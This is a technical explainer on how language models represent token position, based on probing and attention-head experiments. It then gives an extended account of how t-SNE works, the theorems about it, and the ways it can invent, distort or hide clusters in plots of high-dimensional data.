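The model's sharpest previous-token head, in layer 4, keeps nearly the same attention pattern under this edit. The causal mask is the only other source of information about order within a block, so the head must rely on it. Stopping every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers disrupts the head even when the position vectors are intact. Early layers evidently build a new position signal from what each token can attend to, much as a NoPE model does.

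Less precise heads in layers 1 to 3 appear to use this signal in an indirect way. Their attention scores rise towards later tokens. The mask removes everything after the current token, and the heads give the current token itself a low score, which leaves the previous token with the highest one:

| Token | Score before the mask | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two places back | Fairly high | Some attention |
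| Previous | Higher | Most attention |
| Current | Lowered | Little attention |
| Next | Highest | Removed by the mask |

Averaging the rebuilt signal in blocks of ten just before layer 2 badly damages this pattern. The same edit just before layer 4 has little effect on the sharp head, which seems to combine the results of the earlier heads.

The sharp head also affects the output, though the model has other ways to get the same information. In a prompt that asks GPT-2 to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", the model gives "turtle" a 99% probability after "ninja". If the experimenter redirects the head's attention so that "pirate" seems to follow "ninja", and also doubles the head's output, "pirate" becomes the most likely next word, at 65%. Without the doubling, the probabilities hardly change.

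These tests used only a few prompts. They show that GPT-2 can find the previous token without the exact index, but other tasks may still require that index.

### Place in a list under RoPE and NoPE

*Shifting Mechanisms* (September 2026) directly compares what a probe can find with what a model uses. It tested three 665-million-parameter models trained with the same settings. One had RoPE and whole-text attention in every layer. In the other two, half the layers attended only to a 128-token window. One of these used RoPE in every layer, and the other used NoPE in its whole-text layers.

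The probe read the hidden state at each box letter at the start of layer 15 and predicted the letter's place in the list of 20 object-and-box statements. The researchers ran the test eight times, each time with 1,000 new training prompts and 1,000 new test prompts. As a control, a second probe predicted which of 82 objects appeared in the same statement as the box letter.

To find out which information the models use, the researchers asked each model which box held a certain object and copied in the last token's state from a second prompt. They chose the two prompts so that the copied list position, object and answer each pointed to a different box. The model's new answer showed which of the three it had followed. The table gives results for the models trained on texts of 16,000 tokens.

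| Model | Probe for place | Probe for object | Answers following place | Answers following object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, whole text | 94.8% | 99.0% | 17.6% | 56.6% |
| RoPE, with windows | 91.6% | 98.8% | 19.4% | 46.6% |
| RoPE in windows, NoPE elsewhere | 82.7% | 99.4% | 10.0% | 68.6% |

Only 1% to 2% of answers followed the copied answer itself, and most of the rest matched none of the three patterns. In the all-RoPE model, a probe identified an item's position in the list almost 95% of the time, but position determined fewer than one in five answers.

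Removing RoPE from the whole-text layers lowered both the probe's accuracy for place and the share of answers that followed place. *Shifting Mechanisms* suggests that the model relies less on place because it represents place less well. The probe for objects did not get worse, which supports part of this explanation. But the windowed model with RoPE throughout had a lower probe score than the all-RoPE model and followed place slightly more often, so the probe score alone does not predict how much a model uses place. The statements also all have the same form, so a letter's token index nearly determines its place in the list, and the probe may be reading either one.

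The researchers repeated the swaps on 22 larger models and 29 tasks. They divided the number of answers that followed position by the number that followed the object or the copied answer. This ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 models with RoPE in every layer and at most 0.53 in all nine models that varied their positional encoding between layers. The gap is small, and the two groups also differ in training data and much else, but the smaller controlled comparison showed a difference in the same direction.

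The difference may matter in long texts. When several answers in a 16,000-token text were all correct, the small NoPE hybrid found 80.8% of them and the all-RoPE model found 35.0%. But when the models had to choose one of four keys that shared two of their four words, the hybrid scored 57.4% and the RoPE model 84.6%. *Shifting Mechanisms* had predicted this pattern, because a model that searches by content should confuse items with similar content. It did not edit the models' use of position during these tasks, so the evidence linking position use to these scores is correlational.

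## How does t-SNE turn hidden states into a picture?

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives each hidden state a point in the plane, then moves the points to bring near neighbours together. PCA, by contrast, projects the hidden states. To look for position information, a researcher might run t-SNE on the hidden states of several thousand tokens at one layer. The algorithm receives only these vectors, so if a plot shows position by colour, the researcher added the colours afterwards.

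Van der Maaten and Hinton presented t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008) as an improvement on stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), which Hinton and Roweis introduced in 2002.

### From distances to neighbour probabilities

The algorithm first turns distances into probabilities. Seen from hidden state $x_i$, another state $x_j$ has the probability

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

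This is a Gaussian curve centred on $x_i$, and the bandwidth $\sigma_i$ sets its width. Suppose three hidden states have one entry each, with values 0, 1 and 3. With the curve centred on the first state and a bandwidth of 1, the second state has a weight of $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$ and the third has a weight of $e^{-9/2} \approx 0.011$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02.

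The t-SNE perplexity measures how many neighbours such a set of probabilities effectively covers:

$$\mathrm{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

Perplexity equals 10 if ten neighbours are equally likely and the rest have probability zero. For the first state in the example, it is about 1.09 because nearly all the probability goes to one neighbour.

The user chooses one perplexity for the whole dataset, and the algorithm searches for the bandwidth that produces that perplexity at each state. It widens the Gaussian if the perplexity is too low and narrows it if the perplexity is too high. A perplexity of 1.09 at all three states requires bandwidths of 1, 0.61 and 0.79. Each state's nearest neighbour then has a probability of 0.98, even though the third state's nearest neighbour is twice as far away as the first state's.

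This adjustment removes much of the information about density. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other. The clusters came out about the same size in the plot.

Finally, the algorithm averages the two directions, so that each pair has one value:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of states, and the values for all ordered pairs sum to 1. The averaging also keeps outliers from drifting. Each state's values sum to more than $1/2n$, so even a remote state noticeably affects the result.

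### Matching the probabilities in the plane

The points in the plane, $y_1, \dots, y_n$, get similarities of their own, from a curve with a heavier tail than a Gaussian:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l}w_{kl}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

This curve is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives t-SNE its "t". The algorithm looks for points that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

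$$C = \sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The $p_{ij}$ and the $q_{ij}$ each sum to 1, so adding $q_{ij} - p_{ij}$ to each term leaves the total unchanged. It also makes every term zero or positive, so each term can be read as the penalty for misplacing one pair. If two true neighbours have $p = 0.1$ but the map separates them so that $q = 0.001$, the penalty is 0.36, using natural logarithms. If two distant points have $p = 0.001$ but the map places them so close that $q = 0.1$, the penalty is only 0.09. The first penalty grows without limit as the neighbours move further apart, while the second can never exceed $q$. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe the second penalty as wasted probability, because the $q$ given to the distant points is unavailable to other pairs.

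To reduce $C$, the algorithm computes the gradient at each point,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_{j}(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,w_{ij}\,(y_i-y_j),$$

and moves the point a small step in the opposite direction. A pair attracts if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and repels if it is smaller. Suppose the three example states start at 0, 1 and 3 in the map too. The table adds both orders of each pair.

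| Pair | Share among hidden states | Share in the map | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.655 | 0.625 | Attraction |
| 1 and 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | Attraction |
| 0 and 3 | 0.012 | 0.125 | Repulsion |

The first point moves left because repulsion from the third outweighs attraction to the second. The second moves right, towards the third, where the two forces almost cancel. Van der Maaten and Hinton repeated such steps 1,000 times, adding part of the previous step to each new one to speed up the process.

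Leaving out a constant, the cost splits into two terms:

$$C = -\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log w_{ij} + \log\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij} + \text{constant}$$

The first term pulls neighbours together. The second pushes all points apart and does not depend on the hidden states. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) report in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* that modern software sets $p_{j|i}$ to zero for all but the nearest neighbours. The number kept is three times the perplexity, or 90 neighbours at the usual perplexity of 30. On images of handwritten digits, they replaced the Gaussian probabilities with equal values for each image's 15 nearest neighbours and got an almost identical picture. The picture therefore depends mainly on which states are neighbours, and much less on their exact distances.

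### Why the heavy tail spreads points out

A plane has too little room for the neighbourhoods of a high-dimensional space. Doubling the radius around a state multiplies the volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, but the area by only 4 in a plane. Many states can therefore lie at a moderate distance from a given state in the high-dimensional space, and a map that draws the short distances correctly has to place most of them too far away.

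SNE used a Gaussian in the plane as well. Each of these distant points then pulled slightly, and together the pulls squeezed the map towards its centre and closed the gaps between clusters. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem. The heavy tail relieves it because the same similarity then corresponds to a longer distance. The table compares the two curves before normalisation, where two points in the same place have a similarity of 1.

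| Similarity | Distance with SNE's Gaussian | Distance with the heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 9.9 |

t-SNE keeps close pairs almost the same distance apart but moves moderately distant pairs several times further apart. This opens white space between groups, so the width of a gap in the picture is not proportional to the distance between the hidden states.

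### Settings that change the picture

Van der Maaten and Hinton describe t-SNE's results as fairly robust to changes in perplexity and give 5 to 50 as typical values. Wattenberg and colleagues found more variation when they tested three clusters of 50 points, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this spacing well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing well. Perplexity should also be lower than the number of points.

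The cost function has many local minima, so the starting layout matters too. Van der Maaten and Hinton started from small random positions, while some newer software starts from a scaled-down PCA plot. Haridas and Murray (2026) compared the two in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, using 2,000 points along a straight line in three dimensions and a perplexity of 5. Both runs broke the line into pieces. The PCA start preserved the line's shape better, but the random start reached a slightly lower cost (−5.482 against −5.476, omitting the constant term), so the lowest-cost run is not always the most faithful picture.

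Haridas and Murray also give a cost of −1.12 for the line drawn straight, which is much worse than either run, but the cost depends on scale and their figures imply that this line was only about 7 units long. By their formula, stretching it until neighbouring points are one unit apart lowers the cost to about −5.7, which is better than either run. The breaks therefore appear because the search failed to find a better map, not because the cost function favours them.

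Early exaggeration is meant to help with that search by multiplying every $p_{ij}$ by a constant at the start. This strengthens attraction, so clusters contract and have room to move past each other. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for 50 steps, and current software typically uses 12 for 250 steps. *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) found that default settings with a random start tangled points from a straight line. A far larger exaggeration factor with a smaller step size recovered the points' order by the end of the exaggeration phase.

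Some users keep the exaggeration on throughout. Böhm and colleagues found that stronger attraction shows continuous structures better, while stronger repulsion shows separate clusters better and preserves more nearest neighbours. In their digit images, an exaggeration factor of 4 shrank the clusters and brought similar digits such as 4, 7 and 9 together, and a factor of 30 connected all the clusters. These results don't settle which settings are best for sequence data, but position often varies continuously, so the trade-off affects how it appears in a plot.

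Many researchers reduce the data with PCA before running t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 dimensions to save time and suppress noise. But PCA can also delete a weak position signal. In the invented network, the last entry of the hidden state held the index but accounted for only 0.002% of the variance, so PCA would discard the position signal.

The distance measure determines which points count as neighbours. The point (1, 0) is closer to (0, 1) than to (10, 0) in Euclidean distance, but its cosine distance to (10, 0) is zero because cosine distance ignores length. The choice matters for hidden states because the first token's vector can be many times longer than the others. Even with a sensible measure, points may not group by the categories a researcher has in mind. When van der Maaten and Hinton mapped photographs of 40 people, some people's photographs split into two groups, usually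 because the head faced a different way.

When t-SNE starts from random positions, the random seed can also change the picture. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop. At a perplexity of 2, two runs gave a circle and three gave differently broken curves, while at 50 all five looked the same apart from rotation or reflection. They warn that stopping too early can leave clusters looking pinched into lines or dots.

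### Comparison with PCA and UMAP

UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, also arranges points by their neighbours. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) presented it in *UMAP* as a general tool for reducing dimensions as well as for plotting. The table draws on *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025).

| Method | What it tries to preserve | Result | Typical use |
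|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | As much variance as possible | A linear formula that also works on new vectors | Plots, preparing data |
| t-SNE | Each point's near neighbours | Positions for these points only | Plots of clusters |
| UMAP | Each point's near neighbours | Positions for these points only, in the standard version | Plots of clusters, preparing data |

You can check a curve on held-out texts by applying PCA's formula to them, which you can't do with standard t-SNE. But PCA is worse than t-SNE at showing many clusters at once. If ten cluster centres are all equally far apart, they spread evenly over nine dimensions, and a two-dimensional projection can keep only two ninths of the variance between them.

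UMAP's cost has the same attraction term as t-SNE's, apart from scaling, but a different repulsion term:

$$C_{\text{UMAP}} = \sum_{i\neq j}\left[v_{ij}\log\frac{1}{w_{ij}} + \log\frac{1}{1-w_{ij}}\right] + \text{constant}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the similarity of two hidden states before normalisation. Böhm and colleagues trace most of the visible difference between t-SNE and UMAP to a shortcut in UMAP's software. For each attraction it applies, UMAP computes repulsion from only about five randomly chosen points, which makes repulsion much weaker overall. On the digit images, UMAP's plot looked like t-SNE with a constant exaggeration factor of about 4. A pattern that appears in both t-SNE and UMAP is therefore less well confirmed than one that appears in two unrelated methods.

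### Guarantees for well-separated clusters

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE works on data with clear clusters, but mainly for the early exaggeration phase. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that each cluster then shrinks exponentially fast. They require every two members of a cluster of $m$ states to have $p_{ij} \ge 1/(10nm)$, and all points to start within 0.01 of zero on each axis. The exaggeration factor $\alpha$ and the step size $h$ must also satisfy

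$$\frac{1}{100} \le \alpha h\sum_{j \text{ in same cluster}}p_{ij} \le \frac{9}{10}.$$

The cluster's diameter falls until it is at most a constant times

$$h\Big(\alpha\sum_{j \text{ in other clusters}}p_{ij}+\frac{1}{n}\Big),$$

so better-separated clusters shrink to smaller dots. Linderman and Steinerberger recommend a factor of about $n/10$ with a step of 1. For 50,000 states that means 5,000, where the usual settings are a factor of 12 and a step of 200. They say the result also covers the usual settings up to roughly 20,000 points. But the theorem does not stop two clusters from shrinking onto the same spot, which they argue only informally is very unlikely from a random start.

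Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that the clusters stay apart. After the early phase, with a probability of at least 99%, every point is at least twice as far from any point outside its cluster as from any point inside it. The theorem requires, for some number $\gamma$:

- **Roughly spherical clusters.** Each cluster has a typical squared distance $b$. No two of its members are closer than $b/(1+\gamma)$ in squared distance, and each has at least 51% of the cluster within $b$.
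- **Separation.** Members of different clusters have a squared distance of at least $1+\gamma\log n$ times the larger $b$.
- **Few clusters of similar size.** The number of clusters $k$ is much smaller than $n^{1/5}$, and none has less than a tenth of the average size.

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 10,000 states, the separation condition requires states in different clusters to be about 1.4 times as far apart as the typical distance within a cluster. Clusters drawn from round Gaussians in $d$ dimensions meet the condition if their centres are about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is much less than their radius of about $d^{1/2}$. In 768 dimensions, the separation is about 5 and the radius about 28.

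The settings in this theorem are further from normal practice. Arora and colleagues set each bandwidth from the distance to the nearest neighbour rather than from a perplexity, and they stop when the early phase ends. The exaggeration factor must be much larger than $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$ and much smaller than $n$. For two clusters among 10,000 states, these limits are about 3,700 and 10,000, which leaves hardly any room, so the theorem applies mainly to very large datasets.

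*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) reports that Cai and Ma later proved the early phase becomes equivalent to spectral clustering, which groups points using a graph of their similarities. But users normally look at the final picture, and Li and Mossel found that the picture changed significantly after the early phase in their experiments. Their paper, *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026), also proves that the method can fail.

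Neither theorem guarantees that t-SNE will draw positions in order. A smooth curve of positions doesn't meet the conditions of Arora and colleagues, because distances within any stretch range from very short to long and no gap separates one stretch from the next. t-SNE can still draw such a curve. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran it on photographs of 20 objects, each shown at 72 angles, and it drew many of the objects as closed loops with the angles in order. For objects that look similar from the front and the back, the loop bent so that the two views lay close together.

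## When does t-SNE invent clusters or hide them?

Proofs about t-SNE show that if the data has well-separated clusters, the plot keeps them apart. They do not show that clusters in a plot exist in the data. t-SNE can produce clear clusters from data that has none, and it can also fail to show clear clusters in the data.

### Clumps, rings and bent lines

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* demonstrates false clusters with 500 random points from a single Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot seems to show dramatic clusters. Each point effectively has only two neighbours at this setting, so points that happen to be slightly closer together form clumps.

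At a t-SNE perplexity of 30, the clumps disappear and the points spread out almost evenly. Wattenberg and colleagues consider this plot more accurate than any linear projection, because points drawn from a 100-dimensional Gaussian are roughly equally far from one another and lie close to the surface of a sphere.

Cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters are unreliable even when the clusters are real. t-SNE adjusts to local density, which evens out cluster sizes but also bends shapes. Two straight, parallel lines of 75 points each came out slightly bowed, because the middle of a line is more crowded than its ends. In another test, a tight group of 75 points in 50 dimensions had the same centre as a group 50 times as spread out. At a perplexity of 50, t-SNE drew the outer group as a ring. The outer points actually form a round cloud and are all about equally far from the inner group, but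 a reader could mistake the ring for a loop in the data.

### Overlapping groups drawn apart

Overlapping groups cause a subtler problem than pure noise. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, ran t-SNE on 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians. t-SNE moved the points from the overlap towards the edges of the two clusters and made both clusters look tighter than they were.

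To find the cause, they froze the finished plot and added one new point, moving its input gradually from the centre of one Gaussian to the centre of the other. At each step, they looked for the position in the plot that minimised the new point's contribution to the t-SNE loss. That position can jump from one side to the other even though the input changes smoothly, leaving intermediate inputs without an intermediate position in the plot.

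Liu and colleagues found the same effect in features that a neural network computed from photographs. Some photographs that the network could not classify with confidence still appeared in well-separated clusters. A second kind of jump breaks the plot into small fragments at arbitrary places and becomes more common as perplexity falls. This is consistent with the clumps in the random data.

De Bodt and colleagues note that in plots of 3,450 human genomes, t-SNE and UMAP may place a child whose parents come from different continents inside one population's cluster instead of between the two populations' clusters.

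### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE plot cannot show how strong the clusters in the data are. The proof rests on a property that Lee and Verleysen had described in 2011. Let $D_{ij}$ be the squared distance between states $i$ and $j$, and add the same constant $C$ to all of these squared distances. The neighbour probabilities become

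$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-(D_{ij}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-(D_{ik}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}},$$

because the factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in every term and cancels. This holds for any bandwidth, so the search for the right bandwidth also ends at the same value. The cost function is unchanged, and the same starting layout leads to the same plot.

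Suppose two states in the same cluster are always 1 apart and two states in different clusters are always 2 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to each makes them 101 and 104, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.20. The distance between clusters was twice the distance within them and is now only 1.5% larger, but t-SNE draws the same picture.

Such data can exist. If we add one new dimension per state, in which that state has the value $\sqrt{50}$ and all the others have 0, the squared distance between any two states grows by 50 + 50 = 100.

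Bergam and colleagues measure cluster strength with the silhouette score. For each point, it takes the average distance $a$ to the rest of its own cluster and the average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster, and computes

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A silhouette score near 1 means tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means little separation. In the example, the score falls from 0.5 to about 0.015. The general theorem covers any dataset whose score is well defined. For any chosen fraction, an "impostor" dataset exists with that fraction of the original's score and exactly the same possible t-SNE outputs at every perplexity. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

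They also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets are hard to tell apart, but a table of the distances shows much weaker clusters in the impostor.

The impostor does keep the order of neighbours. In the worked example, each state is 10.05 from the states in its own cluster and 10.20 from those in the other, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would never make a mistake. The clusters in the plot therefore reflect a real difference, unlike the clumps in random data, but that difference may be tiny, and the plot doesn't show its size. Whether to call the impostor "unclustered" depends on whether one cares about the ratio of distances or only about their order.

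Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can even be an advantage. If every hidden state has 768 entries, each with independent noise of variance $s^2$, the noise adds about $1{,}536\,s^2$ to every squared distance, give or take about $78\,s^2$. t-SNE cancels the common part, so only the variation around it can affect the plot. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. In their test, two Gaussian clusters looked much the same in the plot at 250 dimensions as at 4,000, although the distances in the data became more equal as the number of dimensions grew.

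Many researchers run PCA first, which breaks the exact cancellation because it discards most of the added dimensions, but this doesn't remove the problem. Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores when they used 1,000 points from two Gaussians in 100 dimensions. UMAP is not exactly invariant either, but its plots of the cells and their impostor showed similar clusters in different places.

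### Small changes with large effects

Multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change a t-SNE plot either, since the bandwidths adjust to match. The plot therefore stays the same if we shrink all the distances almost to nothing and then add 1 to their squares, which can bring every distance as close to 1 as we like. So nearly equidistant datasets can produce every plot t-SNE can produce. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 equidistant points, getting strikingly different plots by changing the squared distances by about 1%.

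Those changes were designed, and a random change of the same size would not usually produce a chosen plot. But the points in many high-dimensional datasets are nearly equidistant, so their plots depend on small differences in distance, and noise can cause some of those differences.

Adding a single point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of all the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot hardly changed.

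The damage comes from how distances behave in high dimensions. If each entry has a variance of 1 within a cluster, the squared distance between two members of the same cluster is about 4,000, because both members contribute variation. The squared distance from a member to the overall mean is only about 2,000, plus a quarter of the squared distance between the cluster centres. Unless the clusters are extremely far apart, the new point at the mean is therefore closer to almost every point than any other point is. It takes a large share of each point's neighbour probability, so members of the same cluster attract each other much less.

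The formal theorem covers only a t-SNE perplexity of 1, where all of a point's probability goes to its nearest neighbour. At that setting, two datasets with silhouette scores of 0 and 0.42 have the same set of possible plots after the extra point is added. The evidence at ordinary settings is experimental, and the effect persisted in tests with 5,000 points. A single point had less effect on UMAP.

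Most single points have little effect on the rest of a t-SNE plot. When Liu and colleagues deleted one point from each of four datasets, the rest of the plot moved by 4% to 7% of its overall size with 1,000 points and by 3% to 4% with 5,000. A point at the mean is unusual because ordinary data in high dimensions lies far from its mean. But a researcher might add one without intending to distort the plot, for example by including the average state as a reference marker before running t-SNE.

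### Outliers pulled into the crowd

t-SNE gives each point a bandwidth wide enough to reach some neighbours, so it pulls even a very remote point towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues prove a limit on how far from the others such a point can appear in the plot. They define a point's outlier number as the width of the empty strip between it and all the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1). In any fully converged plot of a large dataset, this number is at most about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2.

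In financial records where 50 of 5,050 users had committed fraud, PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart from the others, but t-SNE mixed them together. t-SNE also drew outliers as part of the ordinary clusters in synthetic data.

The two kinds of added point had different effects on a t-SNE plot of BBC news articles. The language model RoBERTa turned 2,225 articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 entries. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the five topics intact in the plot. Adding only 220 points near the middle of the data, each a blend of a cluster mean and ten random articles, could halve the plot's silhouette score.

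### Clusters that tuning does not recover

t-SNE can also hide clusters in real data when no point has been added. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, give five examples, from 58,000 space shuttle records to 11 million simulated particle collisions. In each, most of the high neighbour similarities fall within known groups, so t-SNE's input contains the clusters. Yet t-SNE plotted the shuttle records as a single diamond made of many small groups, and the collisions as what they call a hairball.

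On the three smallest datasets, varying the t-SNE perplexity from 10 to 150 did not bring out the major clusters, and neither did changing how heavy the tail of the similarity curve was. Better search methods often reached a lower t-SNE loss but still showed no clusters. Stochastic cluster embedding did show them, although its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss. In these cases the problem is what t-SNE minimises, so a longer search would not help.

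Leaving exaggeration on throughout might have merged the small groups, but Yang and colleagues did not report such runs. Their result therefore concerns standard t-SNE, particularly on large datasets. With 58,000 points and a perplexity of 30, t-SNE pulls each point toward only a very small part of its cluster.

They also checked whether real data meets the conditions of the positive theorems. Linderman and Steinerberger require a minimum similarity between every two members of a cluster. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, 48% of such pairs fell short, as did 23% in a collection of object photographs. For two crescent-shaped clusters the figure was 92%, since the two ends of a crescent are not neighbours. None of the seven datasets tested met the separation condition of Arora and colleagues, for any value of $\gamma$. These conditions are sufficient, so t-SNE can still work on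 data that fails them. It draws the digits well, for example, but the theorems don't explain why.

### When the lowest cost is a dot

A lower t-SNE loss can mean a worse picture, and Li and Mossel describe the picture with the lowest possible loss for one kind of data: random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, all given the same fixed bandwidth. As $d$ and the number of points grow together, this picture gathers nearly all the points in a ball whose radius shrinks towards zero, and the few others lie only slightly further out.

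This happens because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. On a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance between two random points is 2, give or take about 0.06. With a bandwidth of 1, all the neighbour probabilities agree to within a few percent. A good plot therefore needs almost equal similarities too, but no more than three points in a plane can be the same distance from each other, so the plot has to make all distances tiny. If no two points are more than 0.1 apart, every similarity $1/(1+\text{distance}^2)$ is between 0.99 and 1. Li and Mossel show that for exactly equidistant data, the best solution puts all the points on one spot.

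Users of t-SNE rarely see this, partly because the software adjusts the bandwidth for each point. At a perplexity of 30, it narrows each bandwidth until about 30 neighbours stand out. For 1,000 points on the same sphere, that takes a bandwidth of roughly 0.1. A point whose squared distance is 0.06 below average then gets more than ten times the probability of an average one, so the probabilities are far from equal. The algorithm also improves its starting layout step by step and stops at a local minimum, which may not be the best solution.

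Li and Mossel ran ordinary t-SNE on 1,000 points from such spheres:

| Dimensions | Result at a t-SNE perplexity of 30 |
|---|---|
| 2 | A nearly complete circle with one break |
| 3 | Worse, but neighbours mostly stay together |
| 5 | Many points lie next to points that are far away in the data |
| 20 | The plot shrinks sharply during early exaggeration and expands again afterwards |
| 100,000 | It shrinks further, and the final plot is also smaller |

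The tendency the theorem describes becomes visible in the final plot only when the data have far more dimensions than most hidden states do. Early exaggeration makes it visible sooner by strengthening the attraction.

Li and Mossel's theorem is in some tension with that of Arora and colleagues, which guarantees separate clusters. Li and Mossel tested a case where both results should apply, a 20-dimensional sphere with a wide band around its equator removed. t-SNE drew the two remaining caps as separate clusters but showed no recognisable structure inside either cap. Both theorems can hold at once, because two clusters may be tiny and still lie apart. If a plot's axes are scaled to fit the points, readers can't see that the picture has shrunk. Li and Mossel leave open two other explanations: the expansion after early exaggeration may sometimes spoil a good picture, or the algorithm may find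 local minima that give better pictures than the global minimum.

### How much any flat picture must lose

A similar limit applies to other methods. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, treat the data as a graph that links each point to its neighbours. They study maps that place linked points less than some distance $r$ apart and all other pairs at least $\alpha r$ apart. For an overwhelming fraction of all graphs on $n$ points, the number of dimensions such a map needs grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, even when $\alpha$ is below 1 and the two distance ranges may overlap.

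The result is less alarming for moderate datasets than it sounds. With $\alpha = 1$, the explicit bound is

$$\frac{\log(n/4)}{2\log 8},$$

which is only 1.9 for 10,000 points. By the measure of dimension that Snoeck and colleagues use, under which a plane counts as 3, it excludes a flat plot only above about a million points. For ordinary Euclidean space there is a much stricter result from 1989: most graphs need at least $n/15$ dimensions if distance alone is to separate neighbours from the rest.

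"Most graphs" are also unlike most data, because a typical graph links each point at random to about half of the others. Snoeck and colleagues obtain a similar though slightly weaker bound when every point has only a few neighbours, but chains and loops need very few dimensions. Points along a smooth curve form a chain of neighbours, so these theorems don't rule out a flat plot that shows them in order.

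### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists have argued about these distortions more than anyone. Single-cell genomics measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, and papers in the field routinely plot the cells with t-SNE or UMAP. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that such plots do more harm than good, even for exploring data.

They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the original data, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The averages were consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two sets share about 14 of the 30 cells. They also ranked the cell types by their distance from each other, and the rankings in the plot had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the data. Within groups of cells that were originally about equally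 far apart, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance grew by a factor of 4 to 200.

Chari and Pachter add that preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take 1,842 dimensions. That number comes from a general bound that doesn't depend on the data's structure. Cells close to a plane would need far fewer dimensions.

Some of the distortions could mislead a biologist. Two methods for merging datasets from different experiments mixed the cells about equally well, but in the UMAP plots one appeared to have succeeded and the other to have failed. Common software also passes the same table of neighbours to the program that finds clusters and the one that draws the plot, so agreement between the two does not independently confirm the clusters.

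For their best-known argument, they trained a neural network called Picasso to arrange cells in any outline they chose, including an elephant, while preserving distances as well as it could. The elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and it preserved the spread within each type better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores and objected to the choice of measures. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve, and a plain PCA plot beat all the others on them. Lause and colleagues measured neighbourhoods and cell types instead, on the same three datasets:

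| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the plot that have the same cell type | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| A cell's ten original neighbours that remain among its ten nearest | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |

t-SNE and UMAP also led by more than 0.3 on the silhouette score and by more than 0.25 on a measure of how well clusters found in the plot match the cell types. The cell types themselves came from earlier clustering, which might favour methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset with known types and got the same result.

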